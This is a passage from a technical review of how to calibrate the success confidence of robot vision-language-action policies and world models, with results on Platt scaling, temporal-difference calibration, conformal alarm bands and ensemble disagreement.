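OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to have lower calibration error on tasks where they succeeded more often, but UniVLA and NORA showed no clear trend. This may be because each OpenVLA or MolmoAct token corresponds to one part of the command, while UniVLA and NORA compress whole movements into tokens whose probabilities are less closely related to success.

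The constant forecast has the lower Brier score in all 22 combinations, including the 16 that the table leaves out. It uses the success rate of the same rollouts it predicts, which gives it an unfair advantage, but an engineer could estimate that rate well enough from a modest number of trials. Without correction, the average token probability is therefore a worse forecast than the robot's past success rate.

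ECE alone can be misleading, because confidence that is always close to 1 gets a low ECE when failures are rare. When Zollo and Zemel used the highest token probability instead of the average, the resulting confidence was so close to 1 that its ECE nearly equaled the failure rate. For UniVLA, which rarely fails, this gave an ECE of 0.049 across the four task sets, compared with 0.123 for the average.

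### Platt scaling and prompt ensembles

*Platt scaling* is a standard way to correct a confidence. It replaces c with

g(c) = σ(αc + β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

and chooses α and β so that the observed outcomes in a set of calibration rollouts are as probable as possible. If α is positive, the attempts stay in the same order, so ROC-AUC cannot change. If the confidence has no connection to success, the best α is close to 0 and every attempt gets the same number, the success rate. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the correction would have to bring 0.9 down to about 0.53.

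A single correction also treats all parts of the command alike. When Zollo and Zemel calculated the ECE for each part separately, the values differed by up to a factor of two, and no part was consistently the best or worst. They suspect uneven training data: the gripper opens or closes in nearly every demonstration, but a large turn of the wrist may be rare. *Action-wise Platt scaling* therefore gives each part its own correction before averaging:

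c̃ = (1/7) Σ_d σ(α_d max_k p_d(k) + β_d).

The researchers fitted this correction to a random 20% of the rollouts, tested it on the rest, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. For OpenVLA, this meant fitting 14 numbers to 100 rollouts. The correction had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than ordinary Platt scaling and the other standard corrections tested, in some cases by almost 20%. Unlike a single correction, it can also change how the attempts rank by confidence, but the comparison measured only ECE.

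A *prompt ensemble* addresses a different source of error, the wording of the instruction. "Pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug" ask for the same thing but can produce different confidences. A language model writes r rephrasings of the instruction, the VLA computes a confidence for each, and the ensemble reports the mean:

c_ens = (1/r) Σ_i c⁽ⁱ⁾.

The robot still executes the command for the original instruction. The method needs no outcome data but requires r extra runs of the VLA, which can be done in parallel. The results with 20 rephrasings were as follows.

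| Model and tasks | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

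ECE fell by up to 40% for OpenVLA and hardly changed for the others. The small changes in Brier score suggest that the ensemble does little to separate good attempts from bad ones. Part of the benefit may arise because unusual wording lowers confidence in general, which would bring an overconfident model's confidence closer to its success rate whether or not the averaging removes any noise.

On the Goal tasks, only 10% of the rephrasings would have produced exactly the same motion as the original instruction, although the gripper command agreed in more than 99% of cases. The differences in motion were mostly small, but they mean the ensemble averages confidence over somewhat different movements.

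### Why confidence gets worse near the end

Zollo and Zemel also measured calibration at 100 points during each rollout, using OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on the Spatial, Object and Goal tasks. In all six combinations, ECE and Brier score improved sharply until about halfway through the rollout, then levelled off or returned towards their starting values. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed rollouts was also usually widest around the middle. Tests with UniVLA showed a similar pattern.

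A good forecast of success should improve as the outcome becomes clearer, and be close to 0 or 1 by the last step. Token probabilities don't behave this way because they refer to the next command. Early on, an unfamiliar scene or an awkward grasp can make both the next command and the final outcome uncertain, so the two are related. But after a bottle has rolled out of reach, the policy can still assign high probability to the next movement of its empty gripper, so its confidence no longer indicates the chance of success. An engineer therefore can't assume that Platt scaling fitted to first-step confidences will still hold near the end.

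Averaging all confidences so far improved the Brier score throughout the task but generally made ECE worse. The average still reflects an earlier bad moment, so failed attempts get lower values than successful ones. But averaging also narrows the range of values. Near the end, the group with the lowest average still had high confidence, although almost none of its attempts succeeded. Platt scaling could correct much of this error because it adjusts the values and keeps their order, which is already informative.

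The halfway point is harder to use on a real robot than in these experiments. Zollo and Zemel locate it by dividing each step number by the final length of the rollout, which is unknown while the arm is moving. LIBERO also stops successful attempts early, so the halfway point of a failed attempt comes later in absolute time than that of a successful one. A deployed system would need its own estimate of progress, perhaps based on the phase of the task.

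They illustrate such a system with the wine bottle. The system stops the arm if confidence is among the lowest 10% for that point in the task and the gripper is within a few inches of an object. In the rollout where the arm knocked the bottle over, confidence dropped between 20% and 40% of the way through the rollout, early enough for the rule to stop the arm before contact. In another, confidence fell below the limit during the grasp, but the attempt succeeded. These are selected examples, so they don't indicate how often the rule would be right.

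### Temporal-difference calibration

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a small network to predict the final outcome at every step. Let h_t be everything recorded up to step t, and let f(h_t) be the predicted chance of success. Their *sequential Brier score* is the ordinary Brier score applied at that step:

BS(f, t) = E[(f(h_t) − Y)²].

To find the best prediction, consider all attempts that share the history h_t, and let V(h_t) be the fraction of them that eventually succeed. Their expected score splits into the same two terms as the ordinary Brier score:

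E[(f(h_t) − Y)² | h_t] = (f(h_t) − V(h_t))² + V(h_t)(1 − V(h_t)).

The second term doesn't depend on f, so the score is lowest when f(h_t) = V(h_t). In reinforcement learning, V is the *value function*, the expected reward from following a policy from the current point onward. Here the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Any good method for estimating a value function therefore also calibrates a robot's confidence during a task.

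The simplest such method labels every step with the final outcome and trains the network to predict that label. *Temporal-difference learning* instead uses a relationship between successive steps:

V(h_t) = E[V(h_{t+1}) | h_t].

If the chance of success is 70% now, the chances one step later must average 70% over everything that could happen in between. The training loss for a rollout with T steps and outcome y is

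L = Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} (f(h_t) − f̄(h_{t+1}))² + (f(h_T) − y)².

Here f̄ is a copy of the network that stays fixed between periodic updates, so that training moves each prediction towards the next one and not the reverse. The outcome appears only in the last term, but its influence spreads back to the start of the rollout over many rounds of training. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues call the method TDQC, for temporal-difference Q-based calibration (Q usually denotes a value function that depends on the chosen action).

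Suppose 100 training rollouts reach the same grasp on the neck of the bottle, and 70 of them succeed. Ten of the 100 began from an unusual arm position. Labelling by outcome estimates the chance of success from that position using only those ten results, with a standard error of about 0.14. The temporal-difference estimate uses the success rate after the grasp, which comes from all 100 rollouts and has a standard error of about 0.05. However, the temporal-difference method can also spread errors. If the network can't distinguish a firm grasp from a loose one, it will pass the wrong estimate back to every step that leads to either.

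Outcome labels are needed even if the policy copies its demonstrator perfectly. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues show this with a task that has two steps and two actions, a and b. Choosing b at the first step earns the only reward, and the second choice has no effect. The demonstrator always chooses b first and then picks at random. A policy that learns this exactly will assign a probability of 1 to its first action and 0.5 to its second, but the probability that the attempt succeeds is 1 at both steps.

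Another policy could always choose action *a* first and then pick at random. It would have the same action probabilities, 1 and 0.5, but would always fail, so no formula that uses only those probabilities could distinguish the two policies.

### Results on unseen tasks and real arms

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested the loss with the hidden states that *SAFE* uses and, separately, with output probabilities alone, for instance the ten highest for each part of OpenVLA's command. Using only output probabilities would also work for a policy that an engineer can reach only through an interface. They ran the tests on LIBERO-10 and on two sets of real rollouts that the *SAFE* team had published, 532 from a WidowX arm and 780 from a Franka arm. They averaged the results over 21 random splits of the tasks into seen and unseen.

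The table gives Brier scores on unseen tasks for recurrent networks, such as LSTMs. "Outcome" means that every step had the final outcome as its label, and "TD" means the temporal-difference loss. The constant is again s(1 − s), with s the overall success rate. (This UniVLA is a different model from the one of the same name in Zollo and Zemel's tests.)

| Policy and tasks | Constant | Hidden states, outcome | Hidden states, TD | Probabilities, outcome | Probabilities, TD |
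|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX | 0.248 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.240 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.243 | 0.228 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.146 | 0.172 | 0.097 | – | – |

The temporal-difference loss gave a lower score in 10 of the 11 comparisons. Some of the gains are small next to the variation between splits. With OpenVLA's probabilities on LIBERO-10, for example, the score fell by 0.009 and the standard deviation was about 0.02. With hidden states on the two real arms, the improvements are more convincing, at 0.06 and 0.07.

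UniVLA is the exception, because neither version beat the constant. One likely reason is that training gives failures and successes equal total weight, although UniVLA succeeds in 90.6% of attempts. A network trained this way learns the chance of success as if half of all attempts failed. In the Franka data, half of the rollouts for each task are failures even without weighting.

An engineer can correct for this by multiplying the predicted odds of success by s/(1 − s), where s is the success rate in actual use. If s is 0.9, a prediction of 0.5 has odds of 1, which the correction raises to 9, or a probability of 0.9. The correction assumes that successes and failures in use each look like those in the training data.

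Ranking on the real Franka arm remained weak. The best ROC-AUC on unseen tasks was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across the splits, from a network using hidden states and the temporal-difference loss. The same network trained with outcome labels reached 0.57, as did using token probabilities alone with the temporal-difference loss.

A better Brier score doesn't guarantee a better ranking. For OpenVLA's hidden states on LIBERO-10, the temporal-difference loss improved the Brier score from 0.255 to 0.218 but lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.69 to 0.65. On the WidowX arm, *SAFE*'s simpler probe gave the best ranking, with a ROC-AUC of 0.83, although its running total isn't a probability.

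The learned predictor also did not transfer to another setting. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained it on OpenVLA's LIBERO rollouts and tested it on the WidowX arm, its ROC-AUC was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Using such a predictor on a new robot will probably require collecting outcomes on that robot first.

### How low calibration error and chance-level ranking fit together

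The two studies seem to disagree about averaged token probabilities. Zollo and Zemel found an ECE as low as 0.06 for OpenVLA. In tests by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, the same kind of average did no better than chance at ranking failures on unseen tasks, with ROC-AUCs from 0.40 to 0.48.

Most of the conflict disappears when the two studies are compared on the same tasks. The ECE of 0.06 comes from the Object tasks, where OpenVLA succeeds in 88% of attempts. A confidence near 0.9 on every attempt would give a low ECE there, even if confidence were no lower before failures. The Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.106 for a constant confidence, gives no evidence that OpenVLA's confidence separates successes from failures. Four of the six settings in the other study use LIBERO-10, where Zollo and Zemel themselves measured an ECE of 0.381 for OpenVLA.

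The formulas also differ. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues average −log p instead of p, which ranks attempts in the same order as the geometric mean of the probabilities. Zollo and Zemel found the geometric mean to be about as well calibrated as the ordinary mean. But −log p is not a probability, so the two studies' Brier scores for the uncorrected averages are not comparable.

Token probabilities contain information about failure, but averaging them removes much of it. A recurrent network given the ten highest probabilities for each part of OpenVLA's command reached a ROC-AUC of 0.73 on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, compared with 0.48 for the plain average. The network can take into account which part of the command is uncertain and when. Tang and colleagues use the same information through their windows and weights.

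Which measure to check depends on what the number is for:

| Use of the number | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Choosing which attempts an operator should watch first | ROC-AUC, calculated within each task |
| Stopping attempts with a limited number of false alarms | The share of failures caught at that false-alarm rate |
| Weighing the chance of failure against its cost | Brier score, compared with a constant success rate |
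| Forecasting how many of tomorrow's attempts will fail | Mean confidence compared with the success rate |
| Displaying a percentage to an operator | Calibration at the moment of display, and the Brier score |

The wrong choice can lead a planner to continue attempts it should stop. Suppose a failure is ten times as bad as stopping, so the planner should stop when the chance of failure exceeds 10%. OpenVLA's average confidence on LIBERO-10 implies a failure chance of about 9%, so a planner relying on it would let a typical attempt continue, although 47% of attempts fail.

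### Alarm limits for a whole attempt

An alarm that checks the score at every step has many chances to be wrong. Suppose an engineer sets the limit so that a step in a successful attempt exceeds it only 1% of the time. If an attempt has 200 steps and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The robot would interrupt 87% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Reducing this to 5% would require a false-alarm limit of about 0.026% per step, and conformal prediction would need nearly 4,000 successful rollouts to set a threshold that meets it.

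Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* compared a separate limit for each step with two kinds of limit calibrated on whole rollouts. When an alarm required both of the method's scores to exceed their limits at once, the per-step limits flagged 35% of successful attempts, averaged over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, while the whole-rollout limits flagged 16% and 13%. When either score could raise the alarm, the per-step limits flagged 95%.

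The solution is to reduce each rollout to a single number before applying conformal prediction. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, worked this out for curves in general, and Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, used it to monitor robot policies. For a failure score s_t, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect successful rollouts that played no part in training the detector, and divide them into two groups.
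2. From the first group, compute the mean score μ_t and a measure of spread σ_t at each step.
3. For each rollout in the second group, find its largest deviation above the mean, R = max_t (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t.
4. With n rollouts in the second group and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, let q be the value of R with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. During a new attempt, raise the alarm as soon as s_t exceeds μ_t + qσ_t.

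A rollout crosses the limit at some point if and only if its R exceeds q. A new successful attempt therefore adds one more value of R to the list, and the rank argument from the 19-attempt example applies unchanged, whether the attempt has 200 steps or 2,000. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the second group needs at least 19 rollouts, because with fewer the alarm can never go off.

The rollouts used to compute the mean should be separate from those used to measure deviations from it. *Foresight* (2026) describes a compact version that computes both from the same calibration rollouts. A rollout that helped determine the mean tends to lie closer to it than a new one, so the resulting limit can be slightly too tight.

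The limit varies over time because the score does, which is the reason *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) gives for not using a fixed threshold. Suppose the score of successful attempts has a mean of 0.10 and a spread of 0.05 while the arm approaches the bottle, and a mean of 0.30 and a spread of 0.10 during the grasp. If q is 2.4, the limits are 0.22 and 0.54. A score of 0.40 would raise the alarm during the approach but not during the grasp, when some uncertainty is normal.

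A constant limit based on the highest score in each rollout has the same guarantee, but it has to be high enough at every step to allow for the grasp. In the tests of *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, the constant limit caught 59% of failures, the time-varying band caught 72%, and the per-step limits caught 91% and did so earlier. The study's main results use the per-step limits, so its guarantee on false alarms does not cover those results.

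The band guarantees that at most a fraction α of new successful attempts will raise an alarm at any point, provided those attempts are exchangeable with the calibration rollouts. The 16% false-alarm rate above is well over the average target of 5.5%. That test did not meet several of the conditions for this guarantee, because the team deliberately changed object sizes and positions, reused the detector's training rollouts for calibration, and had only ten successful rollouts for each of the two real tasks. A new task can also break exchangeability, and *SAFE* calibrates its band on seen tasks before applying it to unseen ones.

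The guarantee also doesn't cover failed attempts. If the score were random noise, a band with α = 5% would still flag about 5% of successes, but only about 5% of failures. *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring failure with "nominal confidence 1 − α", which is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the attempt is failing.

The chance that a flagged attempt will fail depends on the failure rate and on how many failures the detector catches. If 900 of 1,000 attempts succeed and the detector's band flags 5% of the successes, it raises 45 false alarms. If it also catches 60 of the 100 failures, 60 of its 105 alarms are correct, or 57%. If it catches only 20, 20 of its 65 alarms are correct, or 31%. The band is the same in both cases, so an engineer can tell which one applies only by running the detector on failed attempts.

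## Measuring when a world model's predictions can be trusted

A calibrated success estimate gives the planner the probability that the current attempt will succeed. To choose between actions the robot has not taken yet, the planner also relies on a world model's predictions, which need their own measure of uncertainty.

### How a world model predicts

In many world models for robots, an *encoder* compresses the camera image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and a *dynamics model* predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The size of the latent state varies a lot. One version of Dreamer, a widely used family of world models, uses 230 numbers. DINO-WM, which uses an existing image encoder unchanged, has 384 numbers for each of 256 image patches, or about 98,000 in total.

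During training, the dynamics model learns to match the latent state that the encoder computes from the next real image. Afterwards there are two ways to run it. Let o be an image, z a latent state computed from an image, and ẑ a predicted one:

- With fresh observations: o₁ → z₁ → ẑ₂, then o₂ → z₂ → ẑ₃, and so on. Every prediction starts from a real image and reaches one step ahead.
- Without them: z₁ → ẑ₂ → ẑ₃ → ẑ₄, and so on. Every prediction after the first starts from another prediction.

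A planner has to use the second kind of rollout because the first kind needs images that do not exist yet. An error at one step then becomes part of the input to the next.

### Ensemble disagreement over one step and over many

The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in a world model is the disagreement between several dynamics models. If M models predict g₁, …, g_M for the same latent state z and action a, and ḡ is their average, a simple version is

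D(z, a) = (1/M) Σ_i ‖g_i(z, a) − ḡ(z, a)‖².

Disagreement between the models measures uncertainty about a single step. In a rollout without fresh images, the models start step k from the predicted state ẑ_k, so their disagreement indicates how well the training data support the next prediction, but not how far ẑ_k already is from the real state. Suppose the bottle slips out of the gripper at step 5, but the world model predicts a firm grasp. From step 6 onwards, the models predict how a held bottle moves. The training data cover this well, so the models agree closely even though the real bottle is lying on the table.

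A planner that uses disagreement between models to judge a long rollout assumes that errors lead to unusual states, where the models disagree. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biased Dreams* that this approach works for models that predict joint positions and velocities, but that researchers have often applied it to latent models without checking whether it still works.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

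Berger and colleagues tested this for Dreamer-type models on four simulated tasks: making a pole on a cart swing up, a cheetah run, a one-legged robot hop and a two-legged robot run. They trained two versions of the model on each task, with five random seeds per version and a million steps of experience per run. They measured disagreement with an ensemble of five one-step predictors, and added a decoder that converted latent states into body positions to compare predictions with the simulator.

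For each run, they picked ten starting states with very low disagreement and ten with very high disagreement. From each state, they generated ten 50-step rollouts without fresh images, with the trained policy choosing actions based on the predicted states. They then executed the same actions in the simulator.

The position error grew steadily from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement, however, stayed low throughout from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high but soon fell to the same low level. When the model received a fresh image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones.

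Some of the fall in disagreement would happen anyway, because the team chose the unfamiliar starts for their extreme disagreement, and the states that follow will usually have less. This doesn't explain the results from familiar starts, where the error grew and disagreement never rose.

Berger and colleagues attribute the pattern to an *attractor*, a region of latent space towards which rollouts drift. They reduced the latent states of the best run on each task to two dimensions and plotted the average direction of movement at each point. Rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main paths the model had learned, even where the real robot would have done something else. On a similar cheetah task, the predictions of a model of joint states instead became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, which at least gives a usable warning.

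The team describes this part of the work as qualitative, and a two-dimensional picture of a few rollouts can't establish a mechanism. The study also covers only one family of latent models. The evidence that disagreement does not always track error is stronger, because it comes from measurements across all seeds and tasks.

Over 1,000 random starts per seed, rollouts without fresh images also systematically overestimated the reward that the same actions earned in the simulator, while predictions from fresh images were accurate. This is likely because a trained policy spends most of its time doing the task well, so familiar states tend to have high rewards. If the cheetah stumbles in the simulator, a model that drifts back to familiar states may predict that it keeps running. A planner that picks the action with the highest predicted reward will tend to select actions whose rewards the model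 overestimates.

### Disagreement in other latent models

The drift does not appear in every world model. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three dynamics models for DINO-WM on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Over 50 steps without new images, disagreement kept rising instead of falling back to normal.

Disagreement became a poor guide to error as predictions extended further ahead. Khan and Šiljak used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities rank all cases in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation between disagreement and position error fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 by step 15. Mixing early and late steps gives a higher correlation because both quantities grow with time, but the step number alone ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

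How well disagreement tracks prediction error also depends on which actions the planner considers. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five dynamics models that share an image encoder on the running cheetah. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted latent state when the actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. The predicted states moved towards the training data here too, but they did not show the full attractor pattern that Vakalis had specified in advance.

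An obvious remedy is to add a penalty for distance from the training data, which slightly improved the ranking for those five models. When Vakalis applied the same formula unchanged to two other kinds of world model, the correlation fell from 0.776 to 0.756 in one and from 0.417 to 0.388 in the other. These losses are small, but because of them engineers need to test such a correction on each new model.

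Error in latent space can be a misleading measure of a model's accuracy. In three checkpoints of LeWorldModel, the predicted change in the latent state after five steps pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But when Vakalis used the model to estimate how different actions would affect the cheetah's speed, the estimates were less accurate than assuming the actions made no difference. The part of the latent state that encodes speed is small, so a large error there barely affects the total error. The five models with the shared encoder did better but still underestimated the effects of actions.

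### A slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak also tested whether disagreement rises when the physics changes. They ran 200 pairs of rollouts with identical starts and actions, and changed the physics partway through one rollout in each pair. The models received real images throughout and predicted one step ahead, so the effects of a lasting change could appear in their input.

The table gives each quantity relative to the unchanged rollout. *Observed error* is the difference between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the image that then arrived. The values for the shove are from the step in which it happened.

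| Change | Position error | Disagreement | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by a quarter. A disagreement threshold that flagged 5% of normal rollouts flagged only 2% of those on the slippery floor. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any of the physical changes did.

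To find the cause, Khan and Šiljak tested how the dynamics model uses the three images it receives at each step. A slippery floor is visible only in how the block moves from one image to the next. They replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion. The prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%, both for their own models and for the published DINO-WM model. The models evidently made almost no use of the block's motion.

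Learning it would have improved the models' training predictions only slightly. The training data contained only one level of friction, and the block moved only while the pusher was touching it, so the current image and the action were nearly enough to predict the next image. Adding more models of the same kind would not help, because they would all fail to use the same evidence.

The experiment covers one task, and the three models were trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model, so the exact alarm rates could change with better training. But the finding about motion also holds for the published model. It suggests a simple check for any world model, which is to remove the input that would reveal the change in question and see whether the predictions get worse.

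### Video models that report their confidence

Another approach is to train the world model to estimate its own accuracy. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for a model that generates video of a robot from a starting image and a sequence of actions. Training several copies of such a model would take a great deal of compute, so they added a probe that reads the video model's hidden states.

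The probe outputs a probability for every number in the latent video. Each of these numbers describes one feature of one small image patch at one time, so the confidence has a much finer resolution than a single score for the whole video. If x̂ is the generated value and x* the value from the real video, the probe estimates

q = P(|x̂ − x*| ≤ ε),

where ε is the largest error that still counts as accurate. One version of the probe has a fixed ε, a second sorts errors into ranges, and a third accepts ε as an input, so that the user can choose how strict to be.

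Training works as follows:

1. Let the video model make a prediction for a recorded robot trajectory.
2. Set y to 1 for each latent value that is within ε of the real one, and to 0 for the others.
3. Adjust the probe to reduce the Brier score, (q − y)², which is lowest on average when q is the true probability.
4. Block these adjustments from reaching the video model, which learns only to predict video.

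The last step saves computing time. Leaving it out changed the ECE by only about 0.005.

Mei and colleagues tested calibration on recordings held out of training. The probe with adjustable ε had an ECE of 0.073 on 83 trajectories from DROID, a varied collection of real robot data. Its ECE was only slightly worse, at 0.100, on 50 trajectories they recorded on a real arm with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments. At strict settings of ε the probe tended to be underconfident, which is safer than overconfidence.

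The probe is much weaker at ranking errors by size. A perfect ranking would give a correlation of −1 between confidence and error size, but the probe's correlation was −0.149 on DROID and between −0.17 and −0.37 for two versions on another dataset, Bridge. Generating several videos with the same model and measuring how much they varied did about as well (a correlation of 0.42, against −0.36 for the probe) but needed far more computing time.

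A low average calibration error can also hide poor calibration in the part of the image that matters. If the gripper and the bottle fill 2% of the image, and the probe is 90% confident about those patches but right about only 30% of them, they add at most 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 to the ECE. An engineer should therefore measure calibration separately for the patches that show the gripper and the objects it handles. Even if the probe is well calibrated there, its confidence is the probability that part of an image is accurate, and a planner can't use it as the probability that the bottle reaches the rack.

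Calibration also depends on how the model generates its video. When Mei and colleagues produced the confidence maps with diffusion forcing, a technique that varies the noise level between frames, the ECE rose to about 0.33. Any change to the generation procedure therefore calls for a new calibration test. The theoretical argument for calibration covers only data like the training data, so the result on the 50 unfamiliar trajectories is encouraging but doesn't guarantee calibration on other unfamiliar data.

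### Warning signs that need no error labels

Some signals can be computed without an ensemble or a probe trained on errors. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a Dreamer-type video model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks. They distinguish three ways its videos can look plausible but be wrong. The encoder may misrepresent the scene from the start, for example by replacing an unfamiliar maze with one from the training data. The dynamics model may ignore the action. The video may also gradually depart from what is physically possible, as when a ball jumps back into play.

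They propose three warning signals, all available before the robot acts:

- *Round-trip error*: decode the predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again, and measure how far the result is from the original prediction, ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖.
- *Flow instability*: measure how much the prediction still changes during the last few steps of generating it.
- *Variance between seeds*: generate the prediction several times from different random numbers and measure the spread.

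Each signal also rises when a lot is happening in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide it by the average motion in that task. On 9,000 test sequences, all three signals had a rank correlation with the generated video's error of about 0.80 in absolute value. The table shows each signal's ROC-AUC for identifying two of the failures.

| Signal | Action ignored | Video departs from reality |
|---|---|---|
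| Round-trip error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance between seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Average motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

The last row considerably weakens the evidence in the second column. Hansen and Wang count a video as departing from reality if it is no better than repeating the last real image, and repeating that image is hard to beat when little in the scene moves. Dividing the signals by motion also makes them larger in those scenes, so much of the signals' success at identifying these videos may come from the division. The test also compares tasks, so it shows which tasks the model handles badly but gives little evidence about which moment in a task is risky.

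Hansen and Wang conclude that these errors come mainly from gaps in the training data. Sampling all tasks equally often during further training improved all three signals. They also used the round-trip error to choose what data to collect next. On ten new tasks, the model's average planning score rose from 0.276 before any new data to 0.325 with 50 trajectories per task chosen this way, compared with 0.362 for expert data and 0.228 for random actions. These averages come from three episodes per task, all in simulation, whereas real robots also have to deal with sensor noise and hidden objects.

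*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) learns what a valid next state looks like by adding noise to the latent states of real transitions and training a network to point back towards the originals. The network can then propose a correction to a world model's prediction, and the length of that correction measures how implausible the prediction is. In two simulated navigation tasks with DINO-WM, this length separated the more accurate half of predictions from the less accurate half with ROC-AUCs of 0.80 and 0.69.

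No detector of this kind can catch a prediction that is plausible but belongs to a different action. For example, if the arm will move the bottle left and the model predicts an ordinary move to the right, the predicted state is still valid. Alrasheed and colleagues tried giving the network the action as well, but the ROC-AUC stayed at 0.80.

### Comparing the prediction with the next real image

A robot can measure the prediction error directly once it has acted and the next image has arrived. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares this error with learned uncertainty on a two-armed robot that a technician controls remotely to plug in cables in a data centre. The world model learns only from normal operation. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the next latent state, and the average standard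 deviation is the learned uncertainty.

For each score, Ward and colleagues smoothed the values over time, took the highest value in each trajectory, and set a conformal limit meant to pass 85% of normal trajectories. Using learned uncertainty, they classified 92.0% of the test trajectories correctly, compared with 87.9% using observed error. They suggest that a prediction can match the next image by luck, while a high standard deviation is more consistent evidence of trouble.

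There is too little data to settle this. Each test had seven normal trajectories and nine failures, so a single trajectory changes a score by about 6 percentage points, more than the gap between the two scores. The team also set the limit from only seven calibration trajectories. The rank rule for conformal prediction gives (7 + 1) × 0.85 = 6.8, which rounds up to 7, so the limit is the highest of their seven scores. The share of normal trajectories that passed was close to the expected 87.5%, but it had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across different choices of calibration trajectories.

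Ward and colleagues also tested Push-T, where learned uncertainty was generally higher when they reduced or removed the block's friction. This seems to contradict the slippery-floor result. One possible explanation is that they scored whole rollouts in which a policy reacted to the change, so the block could end up in positions that were unfamiliar to the model regardless of the friction. Khan and Šiljak held the actions fixed and looked one step ahead. The two studies also used different models, and nobody has yet computed both signals on the same rollouts.

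### What is available before acting

| Signal | When it is available | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Before acting, for every predicted step | Correlation of 0.56 with position error one step ahead (Khan and Šiljak) | Can stay low while errors build up, and fell on a slippery floor |
| Learned confidence | Before acting, together with the prediction | ECE of 0.073 on real robot video (Mei and colleagues); 92.0% of cable trajectories classified correctly (Ward and colleagues) | Guaranteed only for data like those used in training |
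| Observed prediction error | After acting, once the next image arrives | Doubled on a slippery floor and rose fivefold after a shove (Khan and Šiljak) | Cannot compare actions that the robot has not taken |

Even a perfect signal of the first two kinds could not detect a change that has left no trace in the model's input. If someone spills oil on the table after the last image, the model's predictions and confidence values will be the same as if the table were dry. Safety filters that use these signals to decide whether to block an action have the same limitation.

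The robot can detect the oil only from the error it observes after touching the bottle. In the middle of the table, a gentle push of a centimetre would expose the change with little risk, and the planner could then discard the rest of its plan. If the bottle stands at the edge, the same push may knock it off before the next image arrives.

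## Passing confidence to a planner without losing its meaning

Planners rarely use a confidence value unchanged. They multiply the values of successive steps, pick the candidate with the highest value, and then act, which changes the situations the model evaluates next. Each of these operations can produce a misleading confidence value even when the original values were calibrated.

### Ten steps at 95%

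Suppose the wine-bottle task has ten steps, such as reaching, grasping and lifting, and the robot has a calibrated confidence of 0.95 in each. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

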